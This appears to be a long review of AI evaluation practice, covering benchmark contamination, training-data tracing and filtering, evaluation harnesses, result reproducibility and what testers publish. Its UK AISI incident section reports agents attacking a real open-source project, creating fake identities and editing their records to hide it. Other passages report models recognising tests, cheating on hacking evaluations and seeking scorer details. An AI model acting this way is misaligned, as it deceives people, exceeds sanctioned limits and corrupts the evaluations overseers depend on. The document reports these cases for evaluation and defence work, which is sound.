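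Training on leaked test questions raised the model's scores less than one might expect. The questions had to make up 16% of the data in the last stage of training before the model's average matched that of Qwen2 7B, a model of similar size. At higher levels of contamination, the model was trained on the leaked questions several hundred times and still did not get all of them right. Godey and colleagues suggest that the ordinary text in the mixture kept the model from memorising them completely. A middling score therefore does not show that a model is free of contamination.

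Training on test questions did some harm to the model's writing. As the share of test questions in the training data rose to 50%, another model's ratings of its stories fell by roughly half a point each for coherence, style and originality, while grammar barely changed. Above 75%, the model memorised the questions so literally that slight changes in the wording of a prompt made its scores fall sharply.

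The most surprising result is the 17-point gain on CareQA, which the model had not seen. Practice with multiple-choice questions or the medical topics in MMLU may have helped. A model that does well on a new test may still have trained on the old ones.

Godey and colleagues also planted harmless oddities in the pretraining data of all their models, including character sequences that make a model switch language and facts about things that don't exist. Researchers developing a method for finding hidden behaviour can try it on these models and check the results against what the developers planted.

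### Detecting contamination without the data

For most models, outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. Comparing its scores on old and new questions can mislead them. A drop may only mean that the new questions are harder, and the absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination, because the CareQA result shows that contamination can raise scores on new questions too.

A tester can also give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, the model has probably seen the question, unless the question quotes something well known. If it doesn't, the tester learns little, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

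Another check is to reword the questions or reorder the answer options. A model that relies on memory should then do worse. Godey and colleagues shuffled the options in their leaked questions before training, which would probably make this check less effective. Their model became extremely sensitive to wording only at very high levels of contamination. Testers who can see word probabilities can also look for questions whose original wording gets an unusually high probability from the model. But a model also assigns high probabilities to plain, predictable sentences that were not in its training data.

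Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which rewarding a model for arbitrary answers improved its test scores as much as rewarding it for correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test in training, so almost any further training brought the answers out. Researchers who didn't know this could credit a useless training method with the improvement. For this reason, Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments, along with practice questions checked for overlap with all the earlier training data.

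Each of these methods can raise a reasonable suspicion, but there is usually an innocent explanation. Finding a copy of the question in the training data is much stronger evidence.

### Tracing an answer to documents

If a model gives dangerous instructions, its developer will want to know whether it copied them from a document that should not have been in the data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that looks for such documents in the full training data of the Olmo models. It works in five steps:

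1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and drops any stretch that is part of a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To choose them, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. Long stretches with rare words have the lowest products.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
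4. It merges stretches that overlap and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the user's prompt and the model's answer.

Liu and colleagues' main example is a model with 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, far too many to read through for each answer. They therefore prepared an index that sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool can look up a phrase in this index as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It takes 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 450 tokens.

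In one example, a model correctly solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one step of its calculation word for word in the training data. A tester who saw only the answer might have assumed the model had worked out that step itself.

A match between an answer and a training document does not prove that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages, or produced it independently. The tool also misses sources the model has paraphrased. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate how relevant the matched documents were on a scale from 0 to 3, and the top document for each answer averaged only 1.82. Other methods estimate how much each training example influenced an answer, but they take far too much computing to use on trillions of tokens.

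### Retraining without hazardous text

Training one model with a set of documents and another without them is the most direct way to find out what the documents contribute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with text about dangerous biology, to test whether a model never trained on such text would be harder to retrain for harm than one whose developer had suppressed the knowledge later.

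The researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of those common in papers on the subject, such as "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. For a second version, they used a small classifier to find and restore the harmless documents among those flagged from the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without the filtering.

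The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46% on this test, far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

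O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

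This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. A well-funded attacker could continue much longer, and the experiment doesn't show when the filtered models would catch up.

Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a passage that contained the answer, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences worked when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the passage. Training models on false information about the subject didn't help either. All the tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

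O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the gap in knowledge to the filtering because the models in this study differed in little besides their data. Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective, but that such cases are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much text they removed. In the studies they reviewed, filtering worked best on whole scientific fields and less well on narrow topics and on tendencies such as toxic language. Whether it works for hacking is an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

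Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model took 56 days on 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. A tester could save money by starting from a copy of the model saved partway through training. The middle stage of training took about a day and a half, so repeating it without certain documents would cost roughly $74,000 at the same prices. But this would not show the effect of documents used earlier in training.

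### What developers disclose about their data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models as of May 2025. The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Stricter criteria probably explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

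Training data was the weakest area. Five of the index's criteria cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could recreate it from the description. On average, the 13 companies met 15% of these criteria, and eight met none. Twelve companies published results from tests of their models' abilities, but none adequately reported how much the test questions overlapped with the training data.

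Companies that released their weights were not always open about their data. Among them, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the whole index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the average for all 13 companies.

Developers have several reasons to keep data private. One is the cost of copyright claims. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit. Liu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs make it easier to find personal information in training data. A dataset may also contain hazardous material, and a list of the documents a developer filtered out could help attackers find such material. Rivals could also copy a good selection of data. The AI company xAI challenged a Californian disclosure law on related grounds, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a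 federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and that xAI is appealing.

Wan and colleagues argue that such pressures cannot explain the differences between companies. IBM met all 34 criteria on how it built its model, including those on data, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. That is good evidence that companies have a choice. But IBM's model was small and cost about $10 million, so the company may have had less to lose than a developer of a leading model.

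### Access without publication

A developer can publish a summary of its data, as California law now requires. Crowell's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the law asks for "high-level" information without defining the term. OpenAI's summary lists broad sources such as public web pages, licensed data and user data. According to Orr, copyright owners can't tell from it whether their work is included. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares such disclosures to nutrition labels. Like a nutrition label, a data summary gives totals, but a tester needs to find individual items.

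Orr argues that even a complete list of contents would not explain why a developer chose them. Published filtering code, like that of Olmo 3, partly addresses this by showing which rules the developer applied, though not always why.

Testers would learn more from searching a model's training data than from reading a summary of it. The core of OLMoTrace is free to use, and the tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data. A closed developer could run it on its own computers and return only the matches, or just their number. However, to check a secret test this way, a tester would have to show the developer the questions, unless the search ran in a secure enclave.

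Developers can also share data with people they have vetted. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack are available only to researchers who apply for them. An auditor could examine a whole training dataset at the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, such as the share of each test's questions that appeared in the data. The public would have to trust the auditor, who would have to trust that the developer had provided everything. The auditor could partly check this by getting the model to recite long passages and seeing whether they appear in the data provided.

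## Shared evaluation software and common formats for results

A tester with access to a model still needs an evaluation harness to give the model tasks and score the results. For years, most organisations wrote their own. Allaire argued in *Announcing Inspect Evals* (2024) that this led to duplicated work, little peer review and fewer evaluations than anyone wanted. He created Inspect, the open-source harness that UK AISI published in May 2024. Many third-party evaluators now use it.

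### Following one task through Inspect

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* uses a version of the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it.

The items are in a dataset, usually a table with two columns. One column holds the input, here the story and the question. The other holds the target, which is "pantry" because Hannah moved the sweater herself.

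A solver controls what happens between the question and the final answer, which is where much of the elicitation happens. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and collects the reply. The example chains three solvers. The first prompts the model to reason step by step, the second collects its answer, and the third has the model criticise and improve that answer.

The scorer then compares the answer with the target. The example uses a language model to judge whether they agree, because a simple search for the word "pantry" would also accept "in the bucket, not the pantry". The model's judgement can be wrong too. Inspect saves the results in a log, where the tester can read individual questions and answers.

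Testing whether a model can break into a practice network requires two more parts, tools and a sandbox. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to run code, edit files or search the web. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where the model's code runs, so that a destructive command does not damage the tester's systems. In this kind of test, the solver is an agent, software that lets the model choose an action, see the result and choose again. Testers can set rules for approving tool calls. They can also give a person the same task through the same software and compare that person's performance with the model's.

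### Who reuses it

UK AISI runs nearly all of its automated evaluations on Inspect, and developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted it, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, hamel.dev's notes on a talk by Allaire. Inspect had just over 50 contributors in November 2024, and UK AISI counted more than 240 by June 2026.

A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. UK AISI started it with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. It includes agent tests that used to take a long time to set up and now run with one command. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) lists the collection's main users as researchers who study evaluation, analysts who prepare results for decision-makers, and technical teams that compare their own models with industry benchmarks.

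Apollo Research switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, having already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that moving the company's tests into partners' software had been painful, and that it hoped Inspect would become the standard way to share them. Inspect also had features that would have taken Apollo Research months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. METR has built its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to the project. These organisations can now share working tests with one another, rather than descriptions of them.

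### The rest of the equipment

A large evaluation needs more than a harness. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, describes the other software and working methods the institute uses and divides them into five layers.

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Repeatable tests that work across model providers and can handle agents |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work |
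| Connect | A link between researchers and model providers that lets the organisation check calls and control costs |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a way to turn research into a working application |
| Scale | Supercomputers for hosting and studying the largest open-weight models |

Others can adopt one layer without the rest. UK AISI links to the code it has released and explains its approach where it has not released code. This saves a new institute a lot of design work, but not the cost of the equipment.

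Reading the results is another bottleneck. A long agent test produces a transcript of everything the agent wrote and did, and an expert may need a long time to work out what happened. In October 2026, UK AISI released an open-source tool for this, described in *Transect* (2026). The tool uses language models to divide up and interpret a transcript, and presents the results in an interactive report. Because the models can be wrong, the report also shows the passages behind each judgement.

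Anthropic has published two open-source tools that use AI models to do more of the tester's work. With Petri, released in October 2025, a tester describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the tested model uses. Another model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Bloom, released that December, starts from a description of one behaviour and generates many situations to measure how often it occurs. Petri is more useful for exploring what a model might do, and Bloom for measuring a behaviour that the tester already suspects. Both tools' results depend on another model's judgement, so testers need to record both the scoring model and the model tested.

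### One model, one test, two scores

Publishing evaluation software does not make everyone's results comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B has been given scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a lengthy investigation, researchers at Hugging Face traced the difference to the harnesses, the software used to run the test.

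Even for a multiple-choice question, a harness's designer has to decide how to score the model. The software can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, or to the full text of each answer. Both methods are defensible, but they can produce different scores, because a model may give the highest probability to the right answer's text but to the wrong letter. A reader who compares two models' scores from different harnesses could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion about which model has more knowledge.

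More than two dozen evaluation harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Every Eval Ever provides a common format for results from any of them, and a public database to hold those results. Persuading everyone to use the same harness is unlikely to work, and it would not help with results already published.

### What Every Eval Ever records

Each record describes one run of a test:

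- who ran it, and whether the result came from a paper, a leaderboard or the contributor's own run
- which model they tested, and how they reached it, such as through a company's interface or with particular software on their own machine
- the settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's outputs are
- what the score means, including whether a higher number is better
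- optionally, every prompt, output and tool call

The meaning of a score depends on the test. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests.

Contributors can submit incomplete records, and the format marks what is missing. Batzner and colleagues allowed this because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. Software automatically converts logs from Inspect and two other popular harnesses. Nobody can quietly overwrite a record once the database accepts it, so both LLaMA scores remain, with their sources.

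By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, many of them variations on popular ones. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000. The estimate excludes agents and reasoning models, which cost far more to test.

For 98% of the results in the database, evaluators did not record which service or company ran the model. Coverage is also uneven, since five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems.

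### What the case studies found

Batzner and colleagues checked whether published results could be reproduced by rerunning three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, another open-source harness, and comparing the scores with the official ones question by question. Most scores matched well, but some did not.

On one benchmark, the official and repeated runs followed the same published procedure but used different questions, because an update to data-processing software had changed the order of the rows from which the questions were selected. On another, the official records for the research model Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it wrote answers and got a few right, so the published zeros came from a fault in how the model had been run. This fault was easy to see in the individual answers, but a table of average scores would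 have hidden it.

Another case study concerned perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. Lower values are better, and researchers often use it to check how much a model has lost through compression. Perplexity equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some software measures length in tokens and some in words, so the same total error for Llama 2 7B gives a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. For OPT-6.7B, another Meta model, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29.

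Llama 2's perplexity (lower is better) is about half of OPT's when measured per token, but only 28% lower when measured per word. If one paper reported the original model's perplexity per word and another reported the compressed version's per token, compression could appear to have improved the model.

The database also helped separate the effect of a model from that of its scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate with two scaffolds, Codex and OpenClaw, but Codex was cheaper and faster. On another, the scaffold Claude Code was cheaper than a rival for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but it made one model more accurate and the other less accurate. Testers who want to know what a model can do should therefore try several scaffolds.

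Batzner and colleagues used models' answers to individual questions to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Their estimates suggest that models may soon get nearly everything right on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while a word-guessing game will remain difficult for longer. Researchers could use such estimates to choose a smaller set of informative questions and save money.

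All of this depends on what contributors submit. The format works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports tests in which several agents work together. If contributors don't record how they ran the model, readers may see that two results disagree but be unable to tell why.

### Evaluation Cards

A database like this is hard for policymakers to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. For each score, the site shows whether the settings needed for a rerun are available, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the result, and whether it agrees with other reports. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary.

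The cards also show exactly what a score refers to. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on the mathematics test MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, in results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. For ordinary tests, the only settings required were the temperature and the maximum answer length, which are not always enough to reproduce the output exactly. Every agent test result lacked a description of the plan and the limits on the agent's work. Some evaluators may have published these details in places the database does not cover, so the figures probably overstate how much is unknown.

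Developers documented their results less well than outsiders did. Where both had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records included about 17% of them.

98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' scores on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of the differences may be random. Still, a reader who finds a single published score has little reason to assume that another tester would get the same one. Safety benchmarks do somewhat better than others in that fewer of their results come from the developer alone.

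### Rerunning a test on a hosted model

Open harnesses work with closed models as well as open ones. A tester using Inspect can switch from one of OpenAI's models to one of Google's by changing the model's name in the command. The harness sends the questions through the developer's interface and scores the replies on the tester's machine.

Testers may be unable to repeat a test even with a good harness and complete settings. One sample command in Inspect's documentation uses "claude-3-5-sonnet-latest", a name that refers to whichever version is current. If Anthropic changed that version, the same command would test a different model. Another sample command runs Llama 2 7B from its public weights, so a tester who keeps a copy of them can keep testing the same model.

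Recording the exact version of a closed model helps only partly, because its developer can still withdraw that version, or change a filter or hidden instruction without changing the name. In an extreme case, OpenAI had already deactivated the main model when METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach.

Open-weight models can have similar problems when testers use them through a hosting company, because the same weights can produce different outputs depending on the company and the version of the software that runs them. Testers can avoid this by running their own copy, if they can afford the hardware.

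Detailed logs are useful even after a model is no longer available. If a tester saved every answer, someone else can check for scoring mistakes or score the answers in a new way. But they cannot ask the model new questions or find out whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the result. The harness also changes over time, and Inspect Evals reached version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026, according to its package listing (UK AISI, *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, 2026). This is a smaller problem than losing the model, because testers can normally install an old version of open-source software.

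### When everyone uses the same software

If three organisations test a model with the same faulty scorer, their results will agree and look like independent confirmation. The LLaMA discrepancy was noticed because two harnesses produced different results. Evaluators who all use Inspect are less likely to notice such errors, so they should occasionally repeat an important result with different software.

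Anyone can inspect open code for mistakes, but benchmark creators have too little incentive to check their work thoroughly or follow good software practice, according to a funding request on Manifund's *Inspect Evals* page. Six staff members at UK AISI and two at CAISI had given the applicants detailed feedback, so some of the people who rely on this software work for governments. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes an expansion of the project to list tests that others maintain. The project plans to show which standards each test meets, but a test could be listed without meeting them.

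The software also depends heavily on a few organisations. UK AISI began Inspect and is still the listed author of Inspect Evals, which is officially in beta. Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, supports some of the related tools. If either ran out of money or changed priorities, others could copy the code and take over. They would have to keep updating it as developers changed their models and interfaces, and this work gets less credit than new research.

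Ready-made tests are as convenient for developers as for independent testers. A developer can run a public benchmark after every change to a model and keep the changes that raise the score. Over time, this makes the score a worse guide to how the model will do on other tasks, even if the questions never enter the training data. Testers can reduce the problem by using public evaluation software to run tasks that they keep private.

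Models may also learn to recognise a familiar test environment. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual or try to cheat. UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations that July. Nobody has shown that using the same harness everywhere makes these problems worse, but published code and transcripts give models more to learn from.

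### UK AISI's testing incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It had run seven models a total of 122 times, with access to the real internet and with the developers' filters against hacking turned off.

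In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, then created fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

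Mythos 5 acted this way in nine of its 43 runs, but this does not mean it would do so about a fifth of the time elsewhere. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the activity came from a single agent's sustained effort.

UK AISI had also made mistakes in setting up the test. Some prompts misled agents into believing that they could not complete the task by the intended route. Others gave agents everything they needed, but some of those agents still went outside the exercise. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The activity had started on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring caught it. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

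The agents used an internet connection that UK AISI had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of their sandbox. The sandbox kept them away from the institute's own systems, as intended, but the decision to allow open internet access left everyone else exposed. The Playbook, published about five weeks before the incident began, already covered how to match containment to risk. Good shared software therefore does not ensure safe configuration, even by the testers who wrote it.

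UK AISI says its choices about internet access and filters were common practice. Other evaluators had problems too. OpenAI says the security company Irregular notified it on 29 July of a separate incident during hacking exercises. Johnson, in CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI as saying that the same testing environment had also produced incidents involving other companies' models.

After its own incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of allowing it by default. UK AISI also planned extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

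These controls may make some tests less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. An agent that cannot download the right tool may score below what it could do outside the test. UK AISI hopes to limit this loss of realism with finer controls on which connections an agent can make. It has published its mistakes, which gives other evaluators a reason to check their own settings, since updating the software may not change them.

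## Which evaluation methods to publish and which to withhold

Testers have to decide separately whether to publish each part of an evaluation, from its aim to the transcripts it produces. For example, they can publish the harness that runs a test but keep the questions secret. Publication lets others check and reuse the work, but it can also spoil the test or help people misuse a model.

### What publishing a test gains

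Besides rerunning a public test or using it on other models, outsiders can look for mistakes in it. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, audited a widely used programming test and judged 15% to 24% of its problems unsolvable. The author told the test's maintainers but received no reply, so finding a mistake does not guarantee that anyone will correct it.

Researchers can also use published transcripts and outputs to answer questions that the original tester never asked. The research group Epoch AI ran several models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and published the code the models wrote. METR then asked people who maintain the projects to review solutions by five of these models. The maintainers would have rejected many solutions that had passed the automatic tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs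 would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The reviewers covered only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR learned more about what the score means without running the models again.

### Three ways publication can do harm

The best-known harm is contamination. A model that can search the web may not need to have trained on the answers, because it can look them up during the test. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview web access for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, it blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It also had another model check the transcripts, and counted an answer as wrong if Mythos Preview had found it on such a site.

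Some tests are dangerous to publish because of what they contain. To measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers may need detailed questions about how to build one, with correct answers. A collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would also help an attacker.

The third harm is that developers can raise a model's score without improving the ability that the test is supposed to measure. As an extreme example, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, trained very small models on the questions and answers from nine of the ten public tests in the HELM-lite collection. One model with only 23 million weights beat the best score on the public leaderboard in eight of the nine tests, including those on medicine and law. It scored zero on the tenth test, which it had not trained on, while the leading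 model scored 97%.

Nobody would mistake such a model for a useful one, but it would be much harder to notice if a developer trained a good model on many tasks that resembled a public test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

Models can also work towards a score themselves. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face breach searched for information about the software that would score them. Published scoring code could help a model find a way to cheat.

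### How much exposure changes a score

Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, in its training data. To see whether this exposure had raised scores, it rewrote 100 questions to have different answers but similar difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview and two rival models all scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorization had helped them little, if at all.

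*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure to test answers by controlling which ones a model saw. The test has 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four values that could be inserted into a piece of code. Only one makes the code work correctly, and the model cannot work out which from the task, so a model that has not seen the answer should score about 25% by guessing.

Singh trained two versions of each model for each programming language. One version's training data included the answers to half of the tasks, and the other's included the answers to the other half. Each answer appeared 64 times. For every task, Singh could compare a version trained on the answer with one that was not. The effect of exposure is the average difference between the two. Differences in task difficulty cannot explain the effect because both versions were tested on the same tasks.

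| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain in points | Gain on reworded tasks | Gain on restructured tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All of these gains are too large to be due to chance. Rewording the tasks barely reduced them. Restructuring the tasks, for example by renaming all the columns in a database, reduced the gain substantially in two of the four cases but did not remove it. A tester therefore cannot fix a leaked test just by rewording it.

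The experiment shows that exposure can raise scores, but subtracting Singh's figures from a real score would not reliably correct it. The tasks measure only whether the model remembers the answer, whereas a capable model can solve many real test questions it has never seen. Singh also added the answers in a final round of fine-tuning, which differs from encountering them among trillions of words of web text. Each version came from a single training run, and the largest gain was more than three times the smallest.

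### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability for about a year and a half. In each problem, a model receives a request from an open-source project, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before a human handled the request. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 from an older set of problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

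In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For one problem, they required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features nobody had asked the model to add.

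That amounts to 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the problems outside the audit were sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about how the group uses the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks.

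Remembering the original solution especially helps a model when a problem is flawed. If the tests require a function name that the problem doesn't state, a programmer can write working code and still fail, while a model that remembers the solution can pass. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. Keeping the selection of problems secret would not have prevented this, because the problems and their solutions came from public projects that many developers use as training data.

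Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used another Claude model to estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory. Across SWE-bench Verified and two related tests, removing the 8% to 15% of problems with the highest estimates reduced the new model's lead by at most 3.5 percentage points.

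This is good evidence that the new model was better at programming than the old one, but weaker evidence that it deserved a score of 93.9%. If the 82 flawed problems were nearly impossible, a model with no inside knowledge should have scored little more than 84%. To reach 93.9%, Claude Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of them. It may have memorized the solutions, or guessed from the existing code what the maintainers would write. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too strict.

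OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public problems are broken. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken problems, and human engineers found 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

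### The Canadian guidance

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators publish as much as they safely can. Its guidance is ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the government department for innovation and industry). At a minimum, evaluators should report five things:

- what the evaluation is meant to find out, and where its results apply
- what they measured and how
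- which model they tested, with its version and settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

Evaluators should consider withholding datasets that contain dangerous information, attack methods that could help people misuse models, and test questions that could end up in training data. How much they share also depends on who receives it. The guidance distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, and from the developer, who may need details of a weakness to fix it.

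In one example from the guidance, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, which indicates how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. The simplest way to estimate the margin is to multiply the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by 1.96, where p is the score and n is the number of questions. Here the standard error is √(0.83 × 0.17/100), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the margin is about 7 points on either side. The guidance's figures match the Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula.

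If a second model answers 87 questions correctly, the 4-point difference has a margin of about 10 points by the same method, so chance could easily explain it. If both models answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be more precise. Few researchers report such uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Testers could report this uncertainty without revealing any questions.

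The guidance does not work through an evaluation part by part, but its reasoning suggests roughly the following division.

| Part | Who can usually see it | Reason for any limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Everyone | None |
| Method | Everyone, apart from techniques for defeating safeguards | Attackers could copy the techniques |
| Prompts | Everyone for ordinary tests; trusted bodies and the developer for successful attacks | The developer needs them for repairs, but attackers could use them too |
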